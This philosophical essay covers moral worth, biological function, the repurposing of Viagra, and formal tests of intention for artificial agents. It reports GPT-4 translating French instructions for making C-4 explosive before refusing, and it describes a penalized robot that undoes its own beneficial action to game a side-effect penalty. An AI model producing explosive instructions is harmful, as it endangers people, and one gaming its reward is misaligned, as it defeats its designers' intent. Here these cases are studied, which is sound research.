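Philosophers use the term "moral worth" for the credit an act earns through its motive. The standard example comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), in which a shopkeeper charges a child the same price as everybody else because honesty is good for business. Kant thought the shopkeeper does what duty requires, but that his act has no moral worth because he does not act from duty. Kant said the same of people who help others out of natural sympathy, a view many readers have found too severe.

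Sympathetic people fare better on two more recent accounts. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly argues that an agent deserves credit for responding to what makes her action right, even if she never thinks of the action as her duty. Her best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. Julia Markovits argues in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010) that an act has moral worth if and only if the agent's reasons for doing it are the reasons that justify it. The shopkeeper still earns no credit on either account. Charging a child a fair price is right because overcharging would cheat her, but he does it for the sake of his trade.

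Tae Wan Kim, a business ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, applied this idea to the ice bucket challenge in a 2015 paper that Nyholm quotes at length. In Kim's example, Alan cares about people with ALS. He knows that his friends Kent and Taylor enjoy attention on Facebook, so he takes the challenge and nominates them. They notice that funny videos get more likes, so they make one that mentions ALS only in passing. Many people see it and learn about the disease, and everyone is happier.

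Kim says Kent and Taylor did something desirable, but that it has less moral worth than the same act by someone who cared about ALS. He also criticises Alan, because a game that offers likes can detach people from the reasons that make their action good. He calls this a "non-reason-tracking form of manipulation" in an abstract published by CHI (2015), a conference on human–computer interaction.

The point about Kent and Taylor is convincing. The complaint against Alan is weaker, because people can only be detached from a reason they already had, and nothing in the story suggests that Kent and Taylor cared about ALS before he nominated them. Without the game they would probably have done nothing, so it took no moral worth away from them. Alan also hid nothing from them. It might have been better to persuade them that ALS matters, as Kim would like, but Alan was not obviously manipulating his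 friends by trying what was likely to work. He passes both of Nyholm's tests for a praiseworthy designer, since he wants people to know about ALS and has no other aim. Nyholm leans towards praising him.

Kim's argument applies better to work, where people may start out with good reasons and lose them. Miller, in *Study Finds That Workplace Gamification Erodes Employee Moral Agency*, summarises a 2026 paper in which Kim says that gamified actions can "remain right in outcome but become defective in moral quality". One of his cases is a pharmaceutical help desk at a company called Omnicare, where an employee said they could not wait to see each night's badges. If that employee used to answer calls because patients needed their medicine, and now does it for the badges, a good motive has been lost even if the calls go better. But the remark shows only that the employee enjoyed the badges, and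 a person can do that and still care about the caller. Showing that one motive had replaced the other would take evidence from before and after the game was introduced.

### The chief executive who needs a competition

Nyholm tests his own view by changing Knobe's story about the chairman. An environmental association offers a large cash prize for the greenest new product. A chief executive says he does not care about the environment at all, but wants the money and, even more, to beat his competitors. He orders the greenest product possible, and his company wins. Nyholm expects readers to deny that the executive helped the environment in a clearly praiseworthy way.

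They will probably agree, but the case is a problem for the second premise. This executive has to help the environment in order to win, so the help is a means he intends, not a side effect. He still deserves little praise, so whether he intended the benefit cannot be the whole explanation. Arpaly and Markovits offer a better one, that the reasons for protecting the environment played no part in his decision.

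In another version, the executive does care about the environment but can't bring himself to do anything for it until the competition motivates him. Nyholm thinks the executive deserves some praise, and that Kent and Taylor would too if they cared a little about ALS. But he suggests that the more a person needs a game to do good, the less praise she deserves for it.

That seems right when needing a game shows that a person does not care much, but it is less convincing when the problem is weakness of will. Suppose that both executives could enter one of two competitions with equal prizes, one for the greenest product and one for the fastest car. The executive who cares about the environment would choose the green one, while the indifferent one would have no reason to prefer either. Their choices would show what they value, even though neither would have acted without a prize. Similarly, a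 person who enters a sponsored race because she knows she will not otherwise raise money for a hospital is using the game to act on a reason she already has, so it would be odd to give her much less credit.

### Do motives matter less when the stakes are high?

A patient whose clinic opened with money from the ice bucket challenge has no reason to care why the donors gave it. Nyholm accepts this kind of reply when the goal is very important. He says that if games could get people to prevent devastating climate change, it might not matter much that the players deserved less praise.

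By contrast, Kim and Werbach worry most about games in which lives are at stake. They imagine two men who compete for points by rescuing a drowning child. The rescue is right and nobody should blame them, but their interest in the points expresses indifference to the child's life, and constantly playing this way could make them worse people. They raise the same worry about a hypothetical game for the codebreakers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, even though most people would approve of anything that helped break Enigma.

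These positions are compatible, because deciding whether to run a game is separate from judging its players. The child's life is worth far more than any damage to the rescuers' characters, so if only a game would get them into the water, somebody should start one. The damage still matters, and a designer who could get the same rescue with less of it should do so. Motives also matter once the prizes stop, because a rescuer who came for the points then has no reason to come back.

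## Natural selection and repurposed drugs: when a lucky effect becomes a purpose

Natural selection has no aims, unlike the company behind a running app. It makes an inherited trait more common when the organisms that carry it leave more offspring. Biologists still say that the heart is for pumping blood, though they don't say this of every useful effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) gives the example of noses, which hold up glasses but are not for holding up glasses. If biologists can distinguish purposes from lucky benefits without a designer, their methods may also help with inventions whose inventors were aiming at something else.

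### What makes pumping the heart's function

The heart pumps blood. It also makes a thumping sound, which doctors listen to for signs of a faulty valve. Both effects are useful, so usefulness alone cannot explain why only pumping is the heart's function.

In 1973 the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. On his definition, the function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

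1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Pumping meets both conditions. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the blood moves because the heart is there. The sound is also a consequence of having a heart, but it does not explain why anything has one. *Function and Teleology* applies the same reasoning to windscreen wipers, which manufacturers fit to cars because they clear water. According to Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, Wright's article redirected the debate, and much of the later literature refines his idea.

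Wright wanted one definition of function for both organs and artefacts, and critics said it was too broad. In 1976 Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a break in a hose carrying poisonous gas. The gas knocks him out before he can repair the hose, so it stays broken. The break is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because of the break. Wright's definition therefore makes releasing gas the function of the break, which is absurd. The gas explains why the break lasted, but no person or selection process chose a broken hose over a sound one.

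The philosopher Ruth Millikan avoids this problem by tying function to a history of selection. Buller's *Etiological theories* gives a standard version of this view, on which a trait has the function of producing an effect if, at some point in its evolutionary history, the trait was selected over alternatives because it had produced that effect. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants than animals whose hearts pumped badly. As far as anyone knows, the sound of the heartbeat never made such a difference. The account also makes sense of malfunction. A heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what hearts did in the animal's ancestors.

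One objection is that William Harvey identified the function of the heart in 1616, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, so he cannot have been talking about natural selection. Millikan, in *Proper functions*, answers that she is offering a theory of what functions are, not an analysis of what people mean by the word "function". People could likewise recognise water long before they knew what it was made of.

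Cummins had rejected the whole approach in *Functional analysis* (1975), arguing that functions explain what a system can do, not why its parts are there. On his account, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system. The heart's pumping contributes to the body's capacity to deliver oxygen, just as pistons contribute to a car's capacity to carry people, and neither claim depends on how the part came to be there.

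On Cummins's account, by contrast, the heart's sound can have a function. The body can deliver oxygen without it, but in a clinic, treated as a system made up of a patient, a doctor and a stethoscope, the sound contributes to the capacity to detect faulty valves. Whether it has a function therefore depends on which system and which capacity someone wants to explain. The capacity need not be a good one, since the same analysis can show how part of the body contributes to a disease. Cummins also accepts that, on this view, a heart that cannot pump lacks the function of pumping rather than malfunctioning.

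Several philosophers, including Millikan, have concluded that biology needs both notions of function, one to explain why a trait exists and another to explain how an organism works. Cummins defines a part's function by what it contributes now, which is close to causal credit, while Wright and Millikan define it by why the part is there, which is close to design credit. On Wright's and Millikan's accounts, a part can therefore provide a real and continuing benefit that is not what the part is for.

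### The fox's path through the snow

In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the American biologist George C. Williams warned that adaptation is "a special and onerous concept" and that biologists should call an effect a function only if design, rather than chance, clearly produced it (quoted in Lewens, *Adaptation*). He used "design" to mean the trait's history of natural selection.

Williams's best-known example is a fox that keeps running along its own tracks in the snow. Its paws flatten the snow, which makes each journey easier than the one before. Richard Dawkins retells the example in a foreword that the Poetry Of Reality Team (2025) published as *Foxes In The Snow*. He says it would be wrong to conclude that the paws are adapted to flattening snow, since they cannot help flattening it. The saved effort is what Williams called a fortuitous benefit.

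Sober and Wilson discuss two more of Williams's examples in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*. Earthworms improve the soil, but their guts evolved because guts fed individual worms. A flying fish's weight brings it back to the water, which keeps it alive, but fish with weight never competed against fish without it. For Sober and Wilson, a trait is an adaptation for doing something only if it evolved because there was selection for it, and was selected because it promoted doing that thing. Whether a trait is an adaptation therefore depends on its past, whereas a trait is adaptive if it improves the organism's prospects of surviving or reproducing.

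Packing snow could become part of what a fox's paws are for if broader paws packed it better and foxes with broader paws left more young as a result. The fox's habit of reusing its tracks could also be an adaptation even if its paws are not adapted to making them, so we have to specify which trait a claim about function concerns.

### Spandrels, feathers and the adaptationist reply

Biologists can be too quick to assume that a useful feature evolved for its present use. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) illustrated this with St Mark's in Venice. The church's dome rests on rounded arches, and where two arches meet they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Gould and Lewontin argued that these spaces are an unavoidable by-product of putting a dome on arches. Artists then filled them with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor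 might think the architect planned the building around them.

They accused many biologists of dividing organisms into separate traits and inventing an adaptive story for each one. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Adaptation, Perfection, Function*, show how arbitrary the division can be. A platypus has a bill and a poison spur, but it also has a particular ratio of eye spacing to ear spacing, and it would be odd to ask what that ratio is for.

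Adaptationists, who expect natural selection to explain most complex traits, have replied in several ways. Dawkins points out that Williams, a leading defender of adaptation, had criticised careless claims about it long before the word "spandrel" entered biology. He adds that some readers mistook Gould and Lewontin's paper for an attack on the idea of adaptation itself. Dawkins requires anyone who claims that a trait is an adaptation to set out a Darwinian route by which it could have evolved, and to show that it benefited whatever selection was acting on, which he takes to be the gene. *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox* (Queller 1995) parodies the title of Gould and Lewontin's paper and criticises its rhetoric.

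The philosopher Daniel Dennett challenged this example in 1995, arguing that the builders of St Mark's had other ways to fill the corners under the dome and chose these surfaces largely because they suited mosaics. If he is right about the history, holding mosaics was part of the spandrels' purpose from the start. That would invalidate Gould and Lewontin's example but not their general point, since the fox's path and the flying fish also illustrate it.

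By-products can also become useful later. In 1982 Gould and the palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word "exaptation" for a useful trait that selection did not build for its current use. Feathers may first have spread because they helped in mating displays, then kept animals warm, and only later helped them fly. The term also covers useful features that selection had never previously favoured for anything. Gould and Vrba reserved the word "function" for what an adaptation does, and called the useful thing an exaptation does an "effect".

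This seems too strict for feathers. Once birds were flying, those with better feathers for flight presumably left more young, so flight helps explain why birds still have feathers. The biologists Endler and McClellan, whom Lewens quotes, use "adaptation" for both cases because selection acts on a trait in a new way as soon as the trait has a new use. Dennett doubted that the distinction made sense. Lewens replies that it does, if we can distinguish a trait that selection has shaped for a task from one that selection has only favoured for doing it.

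Lewens tests this difference with a deliberately absurd example. A fox is born with working wings. It catches more chickens than its rivals, its cubs inherit the wings, and soon most of the foxes can fly. Selection did not shape the wings, which arose by chance, but it spread them because they allowed flight, so by Sober's definition they are adaptations for flying.

A trait can also become common by chance and persist only because it turns out to be useful. Sober's original definition excludes such traits, because selection did not make them common. It also seems to imply that the human appendix is for digestion, even if it stopped helping with digestion long ago. Lewens thinks the obvious remedy is to consider only recent selection, including selection that keeps a trait common. On this view, a trait can gain and lose functions over time.

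### From angina to Viagra

Sildenafil, the drug sold as Viagra, went through a similar change in a few years, and companies and regulators recorded the dates of most of the steps. Chemists at Pfizer made it in England in 1989 as a possible treatment for high blood pressure and angina, the chest pain caused by too little blood reaching the heart muscle. The body uses a chemical messenger, cyclic GMP, to relax the muscle in blood vessel walls, and an enzyme called PDE5 breaks this messenger down. Sildenafil blocks PDE5, so the messenger lasts longer, the vessels stay wider, and more blood gets through.

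The drug's effect on angina disappointed Pfizer. But in 1992 some healthy volunteers who had taken repeated doses reported erections. Ian Osterloh, the doctor who led the trials, later recalled that the team made little of this at first. Other researchers had recently shown that the same chemical messenger helps produce erections, which gave Pfizer a reason to take the reports seriously. In June 1993 the company applied for a patent on the use of such compounds to treat impotence, and later that year it began a small trial in men with the condition. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Viagra for erectile dysfunction on 27 March 1998.

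The best date for the change of purpose is 1993. That year's patent application is good evidence of what Pfizer was then aiming at, although the company may have changed its mind some weeks or months earlier. In 1992 the erections were still an unforeseen side effect. By 1998 Pfizer had been working towards them for five years, so the FDA was approving the drug for a purpose it already had.

The drug was the same in 1993 as in 1989, but Pfizer now made decisions about it differently. The company recruited men with erectile dysfunction, asked them about their sex lives instead of their chest pain, and developed a tablet to take before sex instead of several times a day. The effect on blood pressure, which had been one of the original aims, became a risk that needed a warning. Sildenafil can lower blood pressure dangerously when combined with nitrates, which many people with angina take, so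 it was unsafe for many of the patients Pfizer had first developed it to treat.

The chemists did not intend to treat impotence, even though they set out to widen blood vessels and the drug treats impotence by widening them. They were thinking of the heart and the circulation, and would have made the same choices if the drug had had no effect on erections. Saying they intended this effect because it works the same way describes their aim too broadly. By that reasoning, the engineer who planned the street lamps would have intended to deter burglars.

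Sildenafil later became a treatment for pulmonary arterial hypertension, in which high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs strains the heart. By 2000, doctors were reporting that it seemed to help. Pfizer then sponsored a trial with 278 patients, which Galiè and colleagues published in 2005. After twelve weeks, patients on the lowest dose could walk about 45 metres further in six minutes than those on a placebo. The FDA approved this use in June 2005, and Pfizer sold the drug for it as Revatio. This use was closer to the original work on blood pressure than Viagra was, but Pfizer had not designed the drug for the lungs.

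### What drug law asks about purpose

American law makes purpose part of the definition of a drug. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, drugs include articles "intended for use in the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment, or prevention of disease". Bottled water sold as a drink is therefore a food, but a shop that sells the same water as a cure for cancer is selling an unapproved drug.

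FDA rules refer to a seller's "objective intent", which officials infer from labels, advertisements, salespeople's statements and the circumstances of sale. Since 2021 the rules have also said that the FDA will not treat a company as intending an unapproved use of an approved drug solely because the company knows that doctors prescribe the drug for that use. The rules therefore distinguish between intending an effect and foreseeing it. Under the older wording, such knowledge could oblige a manufacturer to provide labelling for the other use. Knowledge can still count as part of the evidence. A company that sends salespeople to doctors whose patients could only use the drug in an unapproved way will find it hard to argue that it merely foresaw those prescriptions.

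Doctors have more freedom than manufacturers because they may generally prescribe an approved drug for a use the FDA has not approved, which is called off-label prescribing. A doctor who gave sildenafil to a patient with pulmonary hypertension in 2001 intended to treat the lungs, although its label listed only erectile dysfunction. The same tablet can thus have one purpose for its manufacturer and another for the doctor who prescribes it.

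To add a use to a drug's label, a manufacturer must show that the drug works for it. Since 1962 the law has required "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies. The FDA has traditionally looked for two such studies, though a 1997 law lets it accept one plus confirming evidence. For Viagra (sildenafil), Pfizer submitted 21 placebo-controlled trials. In one, published by Goldstein and colleagues in 1998, men taking the drug succeeded in 69% of their attempts at intercourse, compared with 22% for those on placebo.

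A company need not show that it was looking for the effect when it made the drug. It can often reuse safety data from the earlier work, but the FDA has to weigh the risks again, because a risk worth taking to treat a deadly lung disease may not be worth taking for a milder condition. An effect discovered by luck needs the same quality of evidence as a planned one. This is a sensible way to decide whether a drug's benefit justifies its risks, since patients need to know what the drug will do, not what its inventors intended. In patent law, by contrast, it sometimes matters whether anybody recognised a result.

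### How keeping something gives it a purpose

The feathers and the tablets both suggest that when people or a selection process keep a thing over some alternative because of one of its effects, producing that effect becomes part of what the thing is for. In recent work, the philosopher Justin Garson similarly holds that "differential retention" within an organism's lifetime can give a thing a function, as reproduction does in evolution. This helps explain how a newly formed antibody can have a function.

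The phrase "in preference to some alternative" excludes Boorse's broken hose, which stayed broken only because the scientist was unconscious. If he woke up, found a use for the leak and decided not to repair it, the break would gain a purpose. The word "because" excludes effects that people merely tolerate or enjoy. Had sildenafil worked well for angina, Pfizer might have sold it for that and listed erections as a side effect. Erections would then not have been the drug's purpose, even if some patients liked them.

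The drug's new purpose does not change what Pfizer's chemists intended in 1989, which was to treat heart disease. They deserve praise for making a drug that blocked its target so well, but not for wanting to treat impotence. The volunteers who mentioned an embarrassing effect and the researchers who decided to investigate it have a better claim to praise for Viagra, because they helped turn the effect into a treatment, even though they did not plan it.

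### Benefits that nobody has noticed yet

This principle seems unfair to benefits that existed from the start. Suppose a man with both angina and erectile dysfunction had taken sildenafil in an early trial, and it had relieved his erectile dysfunction. The tablet would have helped him as much as it helped a man who bought it in 1998, yet on this view treating erectile dysfunction was not its purpose when he took it. Similarly, Lewens's first winged fox catches chickens from the air, but its wings have no function until selection has favoured them.

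Some philosophers avoid this result by defining a trait's function by its likely effects rather than its history. *Functions*, by Bigelow and Pargetter, defends what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a propensity theory, on which a trait's function depends on what it is disposed to do for the organism's survival. The first fox's wings would then be for flying from the start. Organisational accounts, which tie a part's function to whether it helps maintain the organism that maintains it, can give the same answer. The heart, for example, supplies blood to its own muscle, and the wings help the fox catch chickens, which nourish the wings.

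But looking only at present benefits makes it harder to exclude lucky ones, such as the energy the fox saves because its paws tend to pack down snow. The size of a present benefit also depends on what one compares it with. Lewens notes that people without eyes might be "dead" from infected eye sockets. Compared with that, eyes have the large benefit of preventing infection, but this doesn't show that preventing infection is what eyes are for.

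Under the historical view, a lucky effect lacks only design credit, so the view is also less unfair than it may seem. The tablet still helped the man in the early trial, and his improvement could count towards whether the trial was worthwhile. Some functions also exist before anybody notices them. Hearts were for pumping long before Harvey, because they had been preserved by natural selection for that effect.

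The hardest cases are those in which people keep something because of an effect they have not recognised. In 1966 doctors reported that the heart drug propranolol seemed to prevent migraines in a patient who was taking it for angina. Suppose some earlier patients had stayed on the drug because they felt better, without realising that this was because they had fewer migraines. By Wright's definition, preventing migraine would already have been one of the drug's functions for them, since it helped explain why they were still taking it. But nobody would have intended it or deserved praise for it. It became an intended benefit only when doctors recognised the effect and began to prescribe the drug for migraine.

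## A machine whose side effects help: testing what an artificial agent intended

Unlike a heart drug, some machines choose, at least in the sense that they compare options and take the one that scores highest. When such a machine produces a benefit that nobody asked for, we can ask what the machine was aiming at as well as what its maker was. Computer scientists have defined intention precisely enough to apply the definition to a program, mostly to determine when a machine intended a harm. The same definitions work for benefits.

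### A robot and a blocked drain

A delivery robot earns 10 points for completing its task and can take either of two routes. It loses 2 points on route A, where it also clears a blocked drain. Clearing the drain is worth 5 points to the residents and nothing to the robot. On route B, the robot loses 3 points and leaves the drain blocked. The robot scores 10 − 2 = 8 on route A and 10 − 3 = 7 on route B, so it takes route A.

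We can test whether the robot intended to clear the drain by supposing that somebody will clear it whichever route the robot takes. The scores are still 8 and 7, so the robot still takes route A. Clearing the drain made no difference to its choice, so the benefit was a side effect.

Now suppose route A loses the robot 4 points and a cleared drain earns it 3. Route A scores 10 − 4 + 3 = 9 and route B still scores 7, so the robot takes route A again. But if somebody will clear the drain anyway, the robot gets the extra 3 points on either route. Route B then scores 10 − 3 + 3 = 10 and route A still scores 9, so the robot switches to route B. It was taking route A to get the drain cleared, so it intended the benefit.

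A resident at the window would see both robots do exactly the same thing. Only the imagined change tells them apart.

### The formal definitions

Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, a paper with Max Kleiman-Weiner, states this test for an agent that maximises expected utility. The definition has two steps. The first identifies the variables that the agent is trying to affect, where a variable is anything that can turn out in more than one way, such as whether the drain is clear. Let *a* be the action the agent takes, and let REF(*a*) be a set of other actions to compare it with. The agent intends to affect the variables *O* by doing *a* if and only if some set *O′* contains *O* and meets two conditions:

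1. EU(*a*) ≤ the highest EU(*a′*, with *O′* fixed as *a* would leave it) for any *a′* in REF(*a*), where EU is expected utility.
2. No smaller set taken from *O′* satisfies the first condition.

Under the second step, the agent intends to bring about a particular outcome if it intends to affect the variable, thinks the outcome possible given *a*, and expects no other possible outcome of *a* to be better. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies, she did not intend the death, because survival was the better possibility.

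The definition uses sets because an agent can have several reasons. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and either death would be reason enough. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. If a test fixed one death at a time, he would count as intending neither. Fixing both deaths removes his reason to act, so he intended both. The second condition excludes by-products he did not care about.

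The choice of comparison actions can change the answer. Suppose we compare the second robot's action only with staying at the depot, which scores 0. If the task were guaranteed, staying put would score 10, which is more than 9. The task alone therefore explains the journey, and the robot no longer counts as intending to clear the drain. It counts as intending this only if we also compare its action with route B.

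Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a similar problem with a philanthropist named Daniel. Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, and programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Daniel values each school or clinic at 1, and either programme costs 1 to run, so he chooses programme 1, which has a net value of 8 rather than 6. Compared with doing nothing, he intends to support both schools and clinics. But if programme 2 is one of the comparisons, he intends to support only the schools, because programme 2 would have supported more clinics.

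They suggest comparing an action with the default, which is often doing nothing, and sometimes with what society regards as the moral choice. They accept that people may disagree about the right model. A claim that an agent intended something therefore needs an alternative to compare the agent's action with, just as a claim of causal credit does.

### Intending only what one can affect

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) keeps the central idea but rejects the second step. Its example is an app that recommends videos and scores points when its user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the highest possible score but which the app cannot influence. Because this is the best possible outcome, the earlier definition implies that the app intends the user to "watch" only when she falls asleep, and does not intend the viewing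 that its recommendations produce.

Their own definition ties each outcome to the circumstances in which it occurs, which they call settings. It also replaces single actions with policies, which are rules for choosing actions. An agent following policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of *O* in setting *e* if:

1. There is a set of variables *Y* that contains *O*, and a set of settings for each variable in *Y*, with *e* among the settings for every variable in *O*.
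2. Some other policy in the reference set would do at least as well as π does now, if the variables in *Y* took the values that π would give them in those settings.
3. No smaller set of variables or settings meets the second condition.

The sleeping user is excluded because she leaves the app running no matter what it recommends. Ward and colleagues also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. So under this definition, an agent cannot intend a benefit that it believes it cannot affect.

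### Conditions of action and welcome extras

The formal test does not fit every distinction philosophers draw. The councillors, for example, accepted the glare of the new street lamps only because burglaries would fall. If they value the safety of pedestrians at 10, the lost sleep at −12 and the fall in burglaries at 5, the lamps score 3 and doing nothing scores 0. If burglaries were going to fall anyway, doing nothing would score 5 and the councillors would keep the old lamps, so under the test they intended the fall in burglaries.

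But the fall was a condition of their action, not its purpose. The test cannot distinguish conditions from purposes because it adds everything the agent values into one total. This limitation hardly matters for a delivery robot, but it can matter when we decide how much praise a person deserves.

The test is stricter about benefits that an agent merely welcomes. Suppose that Shepherd's chairman, who was pleased about the environment, values the profit at 10 and the environmental benefit at 3, and that the programme costs him 4. He scores 9 by starting the programme. If the profit were guaranteed, he would score 10 by doing nothing, so the profit alone explains his decision and he did not intend the benefit. Most of Shepherd's participants disagreed, perhaps because they were judging his attitude, whereas the formal definition concerns an agent's reasons for choosing.

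### Testing a machine from the outside

We know the robot's scores because we invented the example. Engineers often cannot tell what a trained system values, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that uses only behaviour. An agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when somebody guarantees that outcome in advance. The set of guaranteed outcomes must again be as small as possible. A resident could test the robot by clearing the drain before breakfast and watching which way it goes.

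The two definitions agree if the agent would choose the best policy under every such change, and would switch only for a strictly higher score. Few real systems are that reliable. Ward and colleagues also accept that the behavioural definition is very broad. A thermostat turns off the heating if somebody has already warmed the room, so it would count as intending the warmth. They say the definition is more appropriate for systems that are better described as rational agents.

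Ward and colleagues tried a test of intention on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. In one conversation, a user thinks he is having a heart attack and asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user also says that an ambulance is already coming, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin unless he is allergic to it. The researchers take this change as evidence that the model intended to get him to seek help.

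In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued if he had mentioned an apple. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first steered him towards "monkey", so it also passed the test for intending a means.

In the last test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the definition implies that the model had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. On either explanation, the test went wrong because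 the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4.

That problem affects the heart attack test too, since a model might treat aspirin as safer to recommend when paramedics are about to arrive. These single conversations illustrate the method but are weak evidence about what GPT-4 intended. A better experiment would guarantee the outcome in many different wordings and compare the results with controls, like the apple, that are equally long but guarantee nothing relevant.

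A yes-or-no answer may also be too crude. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes numerical measures of agency and intention, including an "intention quotient", for investigating an autonomous system after it causes unintended harm.

### Should near-certain side effects count?

Someone who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance may not care whether the passengers die. He would still plant the bomb if they were going to die anyway, so on the tests above he does not intend their deaths. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, argues that a definition fit for legal use has to count those deaths as intended. The criminal law term for this is oblique intent. English juries, for instance, may find that a defendant intended a death if he knew his actions were virtually certain to cause it.

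Under Ashton's definition, an artificial agent obliquely intends a result *x* if it intends some other result *y* by its action, and believes it almost certain either that the action will also cause *x*, or that the action and *y* together will. The second condition covers a bomber who plants an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect insurance money. If the bomb has a 10% chance of exploding, planting it probably kills nobody. But the bomber gets his money only if the plane is destroyed, and in that case the passengers will almost certainly die.

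Ashton expects machines to do harm more often as a side effect than as an aim, because they pursue a narrow goal without common sense. Oblique intent would also be easier to prove, since a court often would not have to work out what the machine was aiming at. He discusses an exception for results that an agent is trying to avoid. A father who throws his child from a burning building knows the fall will cause serious injury, but he is trying to prevent a worse one.

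Ward and colleagues deliberately leave out oblique intent, and different purposes can call for different definitions. If we applied Ashton's definition to benefits, the first robot would intend to clear the drain, provided its model of the world predicted that the drain would clear, and Knobe's indifferent chairman would intend to help the environment.

Ashton's reasons for using oblique intent do not support extending it to benefits. Oblique intent stops people from escaping blame by saying that they were after something else, but nobody needs to escape blame for a benefit. The extension would also make praise very easy to earn, because any shopkeeper who knows that his window lights the pavement would count as lighting it intentionally.

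Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner build this difference between blame and praise into their definitions. An agent can be blameworthy for an outcome it did not intend, but its praiseworthiness for such an outcome is zero. For an intended outcome, praise depends on how much more likely the action made it than the default would have, and on how much the agent gave up to achieve it. Otherwise Bob would deserve praise for Tom's survival simply because he did not shoot him.

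The first robot therefore gets no praise for the drain, but only because the definition excludes unintended benefits. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula makes a common view precise, but they offer little argument for it beyond the observation that we do not usually praise people for what they did not intend.

### Why a penalty on side effects also stops good ones

The first robot worked in a town where its side effect happened to be good, but designers usually worry about bad side effects. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to get a high score from a reward function that its designer has written. The designer may reward carrying a box across a room but forget to penalise breaking a vase on the way. Nobody can list everything a machine should leave alone, so researchers have tried lowering its score for any change it makes.

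Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form of these penalties:

*R*(*s*) = *R*spec(*s*) − λ · *d*(*s*, *b*)

Here *s* is the state of the world, *R*spec is the reward the designer wrote, and *b* is a baseline, often the state that would have resulted if the machine had done nothing. The function *d* measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and λ sets how heavily this distance counts.

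Let the charge for clearing the drain be 2. The first robot now scores 10 − 2 − 2 = 6 on route A and 7 on route B, so it takes route B and the drain stays blocked. The sum of the robot's score, excluding the charge, and the residents' benefit falls from 13 to 7.

A smaller charge does not solve the problem. Suppose that in a second town route A costs the same but blocks a clear drain, which harms the residents by 5. The robot would avoid route A in both towns if the charge were above 1, and in neither if it were below 1. No single value of λ protects the clear drain and also lets the robot unblock the other one, because *d* measures the size of a change, not whether it is an improvement.

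Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant with the same fault. An AI system is rewarded for production and penalized for waste by mass, so it may choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Raising λ, the penalty's weight, eventually shuts the plant, and lowering it brings back the risk of poisoning. They also imagine that the system finds a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost, which it should do but which the penalty discourages. They concede that very good surprises may be unlikely, but think that researchers should not ignore them.

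A penalty for side effects can lead a machine to undo the good it was built to do. In one example, a robot earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls. The penalty is measured against a baseline in which the robot does nothing and the vase breaks. An intact vase departs from that baseline, so the robot collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty. Designers can prevent this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, rather than with having done nothing from the start, but the robot then has less reason to clean up after itself in cases where it should.

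The usual defence of these penalties is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change will more often make things worse. Jeffrey Friedman demanded this kind of reason from anyone who predicts whether unforeseen effects will be good or bad. The defence is persuasive for a living room full of vases, but less so for a blocked drain or carbon dioxide in the air, which people want changed.

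Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, use a less crude measure. Their agent earns extra reward for remaining able to carry out other tasks later, so it avoids breaking a vase that somebody may want to fill with flowers. But this reward alone also gives the agent a reason to take food away from a person who is eating, since future tasks might need it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, which they define as departing from a default course of action for any purpose other than the current task. To prevent it, they give the agent no extra reward for keeping a future task possible if that task would have become impossible under the default course of action.

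This agent would have no incentive to do unrequested favours, and would sometimes have a reason not to. Krakovna and colleagues treat every possible state of the world as an equally likely future goal. If the robot cleared the drain and could not block it again, it would lose reward for every goal that includes a blocked drain, although nobody is likely to set such a goal.

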